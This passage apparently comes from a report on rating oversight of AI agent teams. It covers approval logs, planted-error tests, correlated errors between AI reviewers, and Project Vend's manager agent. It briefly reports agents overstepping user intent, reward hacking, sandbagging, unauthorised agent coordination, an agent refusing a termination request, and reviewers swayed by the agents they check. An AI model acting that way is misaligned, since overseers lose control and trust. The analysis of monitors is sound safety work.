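| Sessions in which Claude needs no approvals | About 20% | Over 40% | More autonomy |
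| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | Less autonomy |

The last two rows show that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance than newer users but interrupt more often. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners have little reason to interrupt because they approve each action in advance, whereas experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. A rater who counted only approvals would conclude that experienced users had given up much of their oversight. But interruptions don't fully replace approvals, because an interruption can come too late.

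Turn lengths also need careful interpretation. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users grew. Anthropic points out that turns get shorter when a model works faster or delegates work to sub-agents that run in parallel. A collective that splits an hour's work among six agents might finish in ten minutes and look less autonomous than one agent working alone.

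For businesses' own products, Anthropic sees only individual *tool calls*, such as running a command or sending a message. It had Claude classify nearly a million of them. People had some involvement in 87 percent of the calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex ones. Overall, 73 percent of calls seemed to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending a customer an email.

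These figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The record may also contain a message from a human even though no human is steering the work. Human involvement can also go uncounted, since a person may check the finished result where Anthropic can't see it. Both errors matter more in collectives, where one agent's instructions to another can look like a person's and any human review may happen several agents away.

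A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts decisions instead of actions. Claude read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and judged whether the person or the agent had made them. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it counts as finished, but only about 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Averaging the two figures would hide this division of labour, and so would counting actions, since each prompt from a person set off about ten actions.

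The same study gives another reason to distrust the human share of text, which can be lower for users who give more precise directions. A prompt from a beginner typically leads to about 600 words of output, and one from an expert to about 3,200. If both prompts are 100 words long, the human share is 14 percent for the beginner and 3 percent for the expert. Yet the study rates users as more expert partly because they give more precise directions, and experts' sessions succeed more often.

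One drawback of counting decisions is that someone has to define what a decision is. A model that counts 50 small coding choices as separate decisions will measure less human involvement than one that groups them together. For a collective, a rater can reduce this problem by using the kinds of decision already on the map.

### Assisted evaluation

These measures all describe how much people take part. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to test how much human help a system needs. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, and a standby user gives only the help that each round allows.

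1. In the first round, the agent works with no help. If it reaches the pass mark on all the main tasks, it is L5.
2. If it fails, the user may do what an L4 approver does, such as approving or refusing actions, and the agent tries again.
3. If it still fails, the user also gives the feedback and preferences of an L3 consultant. Later rounds add the closer involvement of L2 and L1.
4. In every round, the user keeps a record of the help they give. Once the agent passes, the evaluator uses the record to assign a level.

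An agent could need five rounds to reach L1, so evaluators may start at the level they expect the agent to reach. If the agent passes, they repeat the test with less help, and if it fails, they repeat it with more.

Testing how much human help a system needs can reveal differences that measuring accuracy alone would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

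The test works poorly for a collective that checks its own work. Suppose the shop's coder attempts 100 tasks and the pass mark is 90. The coder completes 70 alone and 92 with a user who refuses faulty changes and lets it repair them, so it is L4. The evaluator then tests the coder and the reviewer together as one system. The reviewer refuses the same faulty changes, the coder repairs them, and the pair completes 92 tasks in the first round, so the pair is L5.

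| What the evaluator tests | Tasks completed without a user | Tasks completed with an approving user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone | 70 | 92 | L4 |
| Coder and reviewer | 92 | Not needed | L5 |

The coder needed as much correction as before, but the correction now came from inside the boundary. The L5 result is right in the sense that the pair passed without outside help, but it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that the coder no longer needs checking. It also conflicts with the L4 rating of the shop team in operation, where the agents can still escalate a dispute to the owner. The levels describe a system's design, and passing a test without the user doesn't remove the user from that design.

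The conflict can also go the other way. A collective might be so poor that it fails every round until a person works alongside it. The test would place it at L2, even if its developer had released it with no human supervision. The low rating would then look reassuring even though nobody was helping the agents.

An evaluator should run the test on a collective twice, with its internal reviewers switched on and then off, and publish both scores. If the collective passes 92 of 100 tasks without a user, but 70 when its reviewers are also off, the difference shows how much it depends on its internal checks. The evaluator should also record whether the standby user was a person, since Feng and colleagues allow an AI to play that part. The evaluator should base the level used in the final rating on the collective's design and records of actual use, with the test as supporting evidence.

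### Count decisions by their consequences

Most agent actions matter little, so an average over all of them mainly describes the trivial ones. In Anthropic's data, about 27,000 of every 100,000 tool calls had no apparent human involvement and about 800 were irreversible. We can't tell from these totals how many of the irreversible calls lacked apparent human involvement, which could be anywhere from none to all 800.

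*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for chemistry, proposes a measure that leaves the trivial actions out:

mandatory human-intervention rate = (points at which a human must decide) ÷ (consequential decisions)

For the shop's releases, this rate is zero. The owner decides two cases a week, but only because the agents disagree, and would decide none in a week without disputes. If the owner had to approve all 40 payment changes, the rate would be 20 percent if every release counted as consequential, or 100 percent if only payment changes did. The measure is useful because it separates guaranteed human decisions from those that depend on the agents asking. But whoever defines "consequential" has a good deal of influence over the result.

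The rater should therefore fix the categories before looking at the data. There is good reason to put a decision in a high category if nobody can reverse it, or if it spends money, exposes private information, or changes who may do what later, as an edit to the reviewer's checklist does. A decision shouldn't count as having reached a human if the agent asks a person only after taking an irreversible step, which *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls notification rather than control.

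For the shop, the report might look like this:

| Decisions in one week | Total | A human decides before the effect | Only another agent reviews | Nobody reviews before the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits to the test copy | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Releases that don't affect payments | 160 | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Releases that affect payments | 40 | 2 | 38 | 0 |
| Rentals of test servers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
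| Edits to the reviewer's checklist | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes to agents' permissions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Across all the rows, a human decides 3 of 6,207 cases, or 0.05 percent. The individual rows are far more informative because they show that the owner controls every change of permissions, sees one payment release in 20, and never sees an edit to the checklist. The human involvement rate also barely distinguishes Codex's Auto-review from its full access mode, but the separate column for agents' reviews would distinguish them.

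Counts are better than percentages in the bottom rows, because "100 percent" means little when there was only one case. Rare decisions also need a longer measurement period. The rater can't learn who would approve a checklist edit from a week without any, so the rater should extend those rows to several months or have the team attempt an edit in a test copy.

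## Test whether the reviewers catch errors

The counts for the shop show that an AI reviewer decides 198 of the 200 weekly releases without a human, but not whether its reviews catch errors, because a program that approved every change within a second would produce the same counts.

An approval step should count as oversight only if it can change the outcome, not just delay the work. The reviewer must have the power to stop an action, which the decision map records, and be reasonably likely to use that power when something is wrong. The same standard applies to people and agents, so a rater has to test both.

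A rater can't tell from the number of refusals how well a reviewer catches errors. If the shop's reviewer refuses four changes in a week, it may have caught every faulty change or, if the coders submitted 40 faulty ones, at most a tenth of them. The log would look the same in both cases, and nobody knows how many changes were faulty. To measure the catch rate, someone has to plant faults and count how many the reviewer stops. The rater also needs the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound proposals that the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every fault but keep the shop from releasing anything.

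### Anthropic's test of human approval

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve commands. In its *auto mode*, an AI classifier decides instead and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the classifier with human approval.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

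The testers refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of them. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
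| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a person and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6 percent. That is only six more than the classifier would have stopped alone.

People also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. A rater who tests a human reviewer only on the first few cases of a session will therefore probably overestimate the reviewer's catch rate.

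Figures from ordinary use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic article. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. However, the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands, and users can judge them by what they know they want built.

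Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm each session involved and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and people who choose auto mode may do different work.

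The experiment also has limits. The testers weren't protecting their own code or a real project, so they had less reason to read each prompt closely than a developer with a live database. Each faced only one dangerous command. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The gap is so wide that the result probably still holds for ordinary users, but the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. For example, a bank employee who approves five large payments a day could do much better than 13.6 percent.

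The classifier also did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some work hasn't given it permission to overwrite the project's history.

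The same test shows how catch rates trade off against false alarms. The classifier's fast first stage is told to err towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags.

| | Real overstepping actions missed | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both stages | 17% | 0.4% |

Anthropic accepted more misses to get far fewer interruptions. A developer who quoted only the first stage's catch rate would not be describing the reviewer that people use. Anthropic also warns that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. The experiment doesn't contradict that warning, since it measured how people usually review commands rather than how well they can.

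### What evidence to ask for

Anyone can claim that a person reviews every action, so a rater needs evidence that the reviews are real. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes several kinds of evidence, most of which come from ordinary approval logs.

| Evidence | What would suggest real review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each approval | Long enough to read the proposal, and longer for harder cases | The reviewer may have left the screen open |
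| Edit rate | The reviewer sometimes corrects a proposal before approving it | Edits may be cosmetic |
| Rejection rate | The reviewer sometimes refuses | A low rate may mean that the proposals are good |
| What the screen showed | The account or file affected, and what would happen to it | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Quality of a sample of past reviews | A second expert would have decided the same way | The expert may share the reviewer's assumptions |
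| Planted errors | The reviewer stops most of them | They may be easier to spot than real ones |

In the profile, an agent's autonomy tier depends on this evidence. The tiers run from T0 to T4 and don't match L1 to L5 exactly. At T2, a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task within set limits and asks for help when it is unsure. If the logs show that people accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even though the software is set up for T2, because the agent's proposals go ahead regardless of the person.

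Suppose the shop's owner had to approve all 40 payment changes each week. If each change takes five minutes to read and the owner typically approves it in four seconds, the coders are deciding what customers pay. The rater should then record the approvals as a formal requirement, not as evidence of human control.

Planted errors are the best evidence in the table because they measure the catch rate directly. The profile calls this *habituation testing*. Testers insert proposals that look routine but contain a material mistake. If the reviewer approves one, a safeguard blocks it before it takes effect. In the shop, a tester could submit a change that refunds some customers twice, and the release system would block it whatever the reviewer decided.

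The planted errors should arrive unannounced, among the usual number of sound proposals, and at different times in the working day. There also have to be enough of them, because a reviewer that catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate as low as 86 percent. One that catches all 100 is unlikely to be below 97 percent. Few teams can plant 100 errors in a week, so the test may have to run for months.

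Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests comparing how often a person overrules a machine with how often the machine is wrong. If the shop's coders make a mistake in one change out of 20 and the owner has approved 1,000 changes in a row, the owner isn't reviewing them, even if the documented process includes a review. Ghanem also recommends that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's verdict. Otherwise they may simply adopt it, which leaves no independent second opinion.

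Escalations need their own test because the shop's owner, however good a judge, sees only the cases that the agents escalate. The profile measures whether an agent asks for help at the right moment, how long the person takes to respond and then to understand the situation well enough to act, and what the agent does in the meantime. A tester could plant a fault that the agents ought to escalate and check whether it reaches the owner.

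These measures aren't ready to serve as pass marks because, according to the profile, nobody has yet validated how fast approvals must be, or how rare refusals must be, before a deployment should move from T2 to T3. The profile also calls for protections for the employees whose approvals the rater times and tests, since a manager could use the results to punish them for an impossible workload. For now, publishing the figures is better than converting them into a verdict of "effective" or "ineffective".

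### Testing an AI reviewer

A rater can learn very little from how long an AI reviewer takes to approve work, because it can read a long file in seconds. Planting errors in the work tests an AI reviewer just as well as a human one, and costs much less with the AI.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested how well several models could find misbehaviour in human-labelled records of AI agents' work. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent cheats on its test, and around 80 percent of *sandbagging*, in which an agent hides what it can do. When a model flagged records more readily to catch more cases, it also raised more false alarms.

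Even a 5 percent false alarm rate can be a burden when faults are rare. If ten of the shop's 200 weekly changes are faulty, a reviewer that catches 80 percent of faults stops eight of them. It also refuses nine or ten of the 190 sound changes, so more than half of its refusals are mistakes. Coders or owners who learn this may look for ways around the reviewer.

Two of the models Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to assess the records under the original instructions. A rater should find out what the collective does when its reviewer refuses to answer, crashes or runs out of time. If the release system treats a missing answer as approval, it will release unreviewed work in all three cases.

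A reviewer can also be too easily persuaded. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used AI to read about 1,300 transcripts from the OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission in July 2026. METR reported, as quoted by Hall and Thompson, that the reviewing model "would often uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading.

Anthropic designed its classifier to see the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic tried adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on the overstepping cases. A rater can test for persuasion by planting the same fault twice, once with a plain description and once with a confident argument that the change is safe. If the reviewer catches the fault less often when it comes with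 the argument, the coders have some influence over their own reviewer.

### Do two reviewers miss the same errors?

If the shop's owner adds a second AI reviewer and either one can refuse a change, a fault gets through only when both miss it. How often this happens depends on each reviewer's catch rate, *c*, and on the correlation between their misses, *r*. The correlation is 0 if one reviewer's miss tells us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. For two reviewers with the same catch rate:

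share of faults that both miss = (1 − c)² + r · c(1 − c)

The first term is the share of faults that both reviewers would miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share caused by common blind spots. With a catch rate of 89 percent, a single reviewer misses 11 percent of faults. A second reviewer cuts this to 1.2 percent if their misses are unrelated, but only to 6.1 percent if the correlation is 0.5. Either way, every change would have two approvals on record.

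In Anthropic's experiment, the correlation between the testers' misses and the classifier's was only about 0.09. The testers added very little because they caught so few dangerous commands, not because they missed the same ones as the classifier. A second reviewer is much use only if it is competent and tends to miss different errors from the first.

AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies and with different designs. When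 a model graded the answers of less accurate models, it gave them too much credit because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

Measuring this fairly takes some care because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore adjust for the agreement expected by chance:

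similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than that, and 1 means that they agree completely. The measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every possible answer, so it distinguishes a confident mistake from a near tie. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges rated models similar to themselves more highly, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so upgrading every agent may not fix weak oversight.

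Newer studies measure the correlation itself. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · r)

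Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 effective votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that past about 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions, while we would expect fewer than one such case if the judges were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. A similar estimate for groups of ten people gave between four and six effective votes, so people also share blind spots, but fewer.

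Using reviewers from different companies doesn't reliably prevent them from making the same errors. Kohli's three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 could pick the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Smaller open-weight models were right only about 66 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of just 0.07 with those of the leading models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

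The table applies the formula to some of these correlations. It is only an illustration, because the studies measured errors on questions and comparisons, and the correlation might differ for faults in a shop's software.

| Correlation | Where researchers found it | Faults both reviewers miss if each catches 89% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere; this is full independence | 1.2% |
| 0.21 | Hossain and colleagues, ten judges built from five small open models | 3.3% |
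| 0.39 | Kohli, nine judges from seven families | 5.0% |
| 0.56 | Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 6.7% |
| 1 | Two reviewers that always miss the same faults | 11% |

A weaker reviewer can therefore be the better partner. If the shop paired its 89 percent reviewer with one that caught only 66 percent of faults, and their misses had a correlation of 0.07, both would miss about 4.8 percent of faults. That is a lower share than two 89 percent reviewers would both miss with a correlation of 0.56. But the weaker reviewer would probably raise more false alarms, so the owner would have to decide how much delay to accept for the extra safety.

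The rule for combining reviewers also matters. Kohli found that the panel of nine did no better, or barely better, than its best member, but that panel decided by majority vote, so weaker judges could outvote a stronger one. In the shop, either reviewer can stop a change alone, so a second reviewer can't let through an error that the first one caught, although it can reject more sound changes.

However, some evidence suggests that different models make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios? (2026)* compared three leading models as checkers of agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16 percent on research tasks and 21 percent on coding. These figures aren't correlations, and how far they exceed chance depends on how often each model errs. If overlap means the percentage of all errors that are shared, two checkers that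 each miss 11 percent of faults would overlap by about 6 percent by chance alone. The result is still a good reason to test the reviewers in use rather than assume from other studies that their errors overlap heavily.

Shared blind spots reduce the benefit of a second check but needn't eliminate it. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people had independently written the same missile-launch program. Coding agents wrote 48 versions using different models and programming languages, and the researchers ran each one on a million test cases. At least two versions failed on 429 of the cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake about circles. Yet when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell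 from 387 to 131.

### Does the reviewer share the coders' blind spots?

A single reviewer that resembles the agents it reviews can share their mistakes. If a coder wrongly thinks a pattern is safe, the reviewer may think so too. Planted errors from other sources will then overstate how well the reviewer does in practice, because it misses the kinds of fault that its coders tend to produce.

Ghanem proposes a way to detect this. If the coders' faults and the reviewer's misses were unrelated, the share of changes that are faulty and get through would equal the coders' fault rate multiplied by the reviewer's miss rate. When the same situations are hard for both, more faults get through than this. Ghanem's *coincident-failure ratio* compares the two, and it simplifies to:

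ratio = (reviewer's miss rate on the coders' own faults) ÷ (reviewer's miss rate on faults from elsewhere)

A ratio of 1 means the reviewer is independent of the coders, and anything higher means they tend to fail together. For example, the shop's coders might make 20 faulty changes in a week. If the reviewer misses 11 percent of planted faults that came from elsewhere, we would expect it to miss an average of 2.2 of the 20. If it misses six, the ratio is about 2.7.

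To apply this to a collective, a rater would:

1. collect test cases for each kind of fault that matters, such as payment errors and security holes, along with sound changes for comparison;
2. plant faults that the coders didn't produce and record how many the reviewer misses;
3. have the coders work on test tasks, find their faults by some other means, and record how many of those the reviewer misses;
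4. calculate the ratio for each kind of fault, with a margin of error;
5. repeat the test whenever a coder or reviewer gets a new model.

Separate ratios are useful because a reviewer may be independent of the coders on simple programming errors but not on errors about who should see a customer's order. The rater should also keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly, so nobody can tune the reviewer to pass.

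The third step is the hardest because somebody has to find the faults the reviewer missed. If the rater uses another AI model for this, that model may miss them too, and the ratio will look better than it is. Human experts, bugs customers report later and ordinary testing software are safer sources. Ghanem reports no experiment of his own and treats the claim that similar coders and reviewers fail together as a hypothesis to test.

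*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes close to testing this. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7 percent. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original model. This is a small study by one author, but it is enough to show that we can't assume a reviewer will catch more errors just because it comes from a different company.

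Ghanem considers ordinary software tools a better source of independence for the faults they cover. A program that runs every payment calculation and compares the totals doesn't rely on a language model's judgment of whether the code is correct. But it finds only the errors that somebody thought to test for. Neither tools nor extra AI reviewers can show whether the checklist covers the right things. If the owner's goals are ambiguous, the coders and every reviewer may all misread them in the same way.

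### A manager with the same weaknesses

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real case of one AI agent overseeing another in Anthropic's offices. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop, and in the first phase it lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, which set targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

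In principle, this was binding internal oversight, and some of the results look good. The number of discounts fell by about 80 percent, Claudius gave away half as many items, and the manager refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently.

But the manager approved about eight times as many such requests as it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price of a sale rather than part of it. A rater who measured only discounts would have concluded that the manager was strict, even though some of its generosity had shifted to refunds and credits. Planted errors should therefore cover every way of causing the same harm, including those that a new reviewer makes more attractive.

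The manager shared Claudius's blind spots, which Anthropic attributes to both agents using the same underlying model. When an employee suggested a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The two agents also sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", so regular contact between a reviewer and the agent it supervises isn't evidence of supervision.

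The shop became more profitable, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. Claudius also got newer models, better tools and a rule to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic counts this rule among the most effective changes. Because so much changed at once, we can't say exactly how much harm or good the manager did. A rater could have found out by switching the manager off for a few weeks, or by sending it requests it ought to refuse.

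### Lower risk does not mean lower autonomy

Developers who have built a good AI reviewer may feel that a rating that counts only human reviewers is unfair. If a person who catches 14 percent of dangerous commands lowers a team's autonomy level and a program that catches 89 percent doesn't, the rating seems to reward the worse check. An owner could even get a lower level by replacing the program with the person, which would make the system more dangerous.

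This complaint is partly right, and the tests above address that part. A human approval that almost never changes the outcome shouldn't lower the level much, if at all. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused some commands, but after 50 prompts their approval was almost meaningless. A rater who gave it full credit would make the mistake that the financial-services profile warns against.

The rest of the complaint treats autonomy and risk as the same thing. Even a reviewer that caught every fault would lower the risk without reducing autonomy, since it would add no human decisions. In the financial-services profile's example, looking only at the actions involved, an agent that reads documents without supervision is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with one click. The first agent is more autonomous, but it can't move money. The profile also notes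 that an agent with no human approver but a well-tested way to stop safely may be less dangerous than one that relies on an inattentive person.

Ghanem accepts that independent checks needn't come from people, but argues that people still have three jobs even if a good AI reviewer makes a system safer: deciding what the system should do, answering for what it does, and stopping it when its internal checks may have failed. The second job depends on current law, which could change. None of the three requires a person to approve each action.

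Deciding what the system should do is the clearest example, because it often doesn't involve catching errors. Many plans that Claude Code's users reject are probably safe and workable but not what the user wants. The shop's reviewer could approve an error-free change that makes refunds faster by no longer asking customers for a reason. The owner should decide whether to do that, and a higher catch rate doesn't give the owner any more say.

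## Place the human members of a mixed team

In most of the examples so far, the only human has been the owner, who is outside the shop team. Suppose the owner hires someone to work alongside the five agents. The team is now mixed, but a rater can't yet know whether its autonomy level should fall. The new employee might be able to refuse any change, or might only pack parcels when the planner asks. If having a person on the team were enough to lower the level, a developer could get a lower rating by adding someone who can't affect any decision.

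### Four positions a person can hold

A *director* sets the agents' tasks and can change or cancel them. A *peer* reviews the agents' work and submits work for them to review. A *worker* carries out the agents' instructions. An *outside overseer* can approve, correct or stop the team's actions from outside the team. The table shows whose approvals, corrections and refusals count as oversight under each rule.

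| Position | Example in the shop | Any-agent rule | Human-only rule | Outsider rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director inside the team | A lead developer who assigns the coders' tasks and can cancel them | Count | Count | Don't count |
| Peer | A programmer who reviews the coders' changes and whose own changes the reviewer checks | Count | Count | Don't count |
| Worker | A packer who sends out parcels when the planner asks | No oversight to count | No oversight to count | No oversight to count |
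| Outside overseer | The owner | Count | Count | Count |

Some of what these people do is the team's work rather than oversight, such as when the programmer writes code. On the L1 to L5 scale, a director who makes the request is the user, so the director's involvement helps set the level. A peer didn't make the request, so the rater should record the peer's refusals separately, like any other reviewer's.

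One person can also move between positions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes vending machines that AI agents run as businesses. For a fee, the company's staff may order or restock goods when an agent asks. An employee who refills a machine on request is a worker for that task, but would be an outside overseer when deciding whether to switch the agent off. The rater therefore has to classify people's actions rather than the people.

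Ghanem similarly distinguishes three human roles. An *operator* approves or performs individual actions. A *supervisor* sets limits in advance on what the machine may do alone, watches it work, can veto or halt it, and inspects a sample afterwards. An *accountable owner* decides what the system is for, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. Ghanem wants the accountable owner to be independent of the team that builds or operates the models. The shop's owner would probably fail that condition because they also run the agents.

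The operator role is too broad for rating a mixed team because it includes both people who perform actions and people who approve them. Ghanem's own five-level scale puts an action at the lowest level if a person performs it, so the packer's work would look like the least autonomous part of the shop, even though the planner decides what to send and when. The scale is meant for software security, where a machine at the lowest level only supplies information, and it doesn't cover a machine that gives people orders.

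### Testing a person's authority

Ghanem writes that an operator who lacks the competence, information or time to judge an action "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". A rater can hold directors, peers and outside overseers to the same standard, and should also check whether they have the authority to refuse and whether the agents can penalise them for refusing.

A person has authority over an action only if they can stop it, not just decline to take part. The packer who refuses to send a parcel has no authority over the shipment if the planner can book a courier to collect it. The simplest check is to have the person refuse a harmless test proposal and see whether it goes ahead by another route.

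It also matters who gives the order. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a *Fortune* staff member asked an Andon Labs agent to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. The agent refused, arguably rightly, because the person was a customer. But a rater would want to see the same order work when the operator gives it, through a switch that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

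A rater can check whether a human peer has time to read the changes they approve. At five minutes each, the shop's 200 weekly changes take almost 17 hours to read, and a peer with five hours a week for reviewing can read only 60. If that person is logged as approving all 200, the rater shouldn't count more than 60 as reviewed by a human. When reviewers can't keep up, Ghanem would rather let the agents act alone within limits set by a person, and have people inspect a sample, than have people approve everything faster.

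The reviewer also needs to see the evidence for a proposal, where it came from, how uncertain the agent is and what limits apply. Ghanem suggests checking past decisions for missing information. The rater should find out who writes the summaries people read. If a coding agent summarises its own change, it largely controls what the human reviewer knows about that change.

A competent reviewer could do the task without help. Ghanem would test this by planting faults for the person to find unaided, and would schedule regular practice so that skills don't fade. These measures respond to a problem Bainbridge identified four decades ago. As automation becomes more reliable, the cases left to people become rarer and harder, and people have less practice when one arrives. Authority can't make up for poor judgement or inattention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment on human approval could refuse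 any command, but most approved the dangerous one.

The last test matters because an agent may manage the people who are supposed to check it. Ghanem would check whether reviewers are organisationally separate from the people who build or operate the models, but in a mixed team a reviewer may report to an agent. If the planner sets the programmer's hours and scores their performance, the programmer could lose pay for refusing one of its proposals. A rater should find out who controls hours, pay and performance scores, and whether people who often refuse proposals get less work afterwards. The rater should also check who assigns reviews, because agents don't have to punish anyone if they can send the next change to a more lenient reviewer.

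A person can pass these tests for one kind of decision and fail them for another. The programmer might judge the checkout page well but know little about payments. The rater should therefore apply the tests separately to each row of the decision map.

### One vote among five

Suppose the programmer and four agents vote on every change, and three votes are enough to release it. The programmer's vote decides the result only when the agents split two to two. If each agent votes independently and is equally likely to vote for or against, there are 16 equally likely combinations of agent votes.

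| Agents in favour | Combinations | Does the human's vote decide the result? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | No, the change passes anyway |
| 3 | 4 | No, the change passes anyway |
| 2 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | No, the change fails anyway |
| 0 | 1 | No, the change fails anyway |

The human programmer's vote is decisive in 6 of 16 cases, or 37.5 percent. If the programmer is also equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, each agent's vote is decisive just as often, so the programmer has no more control than any other member.

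Agents are unlikely to vote this evenly, because most changes in a working team are probably good enough to approve. If each agent independently approves a change with probability *p*, then:

share of changes the human's vote decides = 6p²(1 − p)²

If each agent independently approves 90 percent of changes, the human's vote decides only 4.9 percent of changes. Agents may also vote alike because they share a model or blind spots. If all four always agree, the human's vote is never decisive. Suppose instead that the agents vote as a bloc some of the time and independently the rest of the time, and are equally likely to approve or refuse. With a correlation of *r* between their votes, the human's vote decides 37.5 percent × (1 − *r*) of changes. The table uses *r* = 0.39, the average correlation Kohli found between AI judges' errors, although votes on software could be more or less correlated.

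| How the four agents vote | Changes the human's vote decides | Out of 200 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly and independently | 37.5% | 75 |
| Evenly, with a correlation of 0.39 | 22.9% | 46 |
| Independently, each approving 90% | 4.9% | 10 |
| Always the same way | 0% | 0 |

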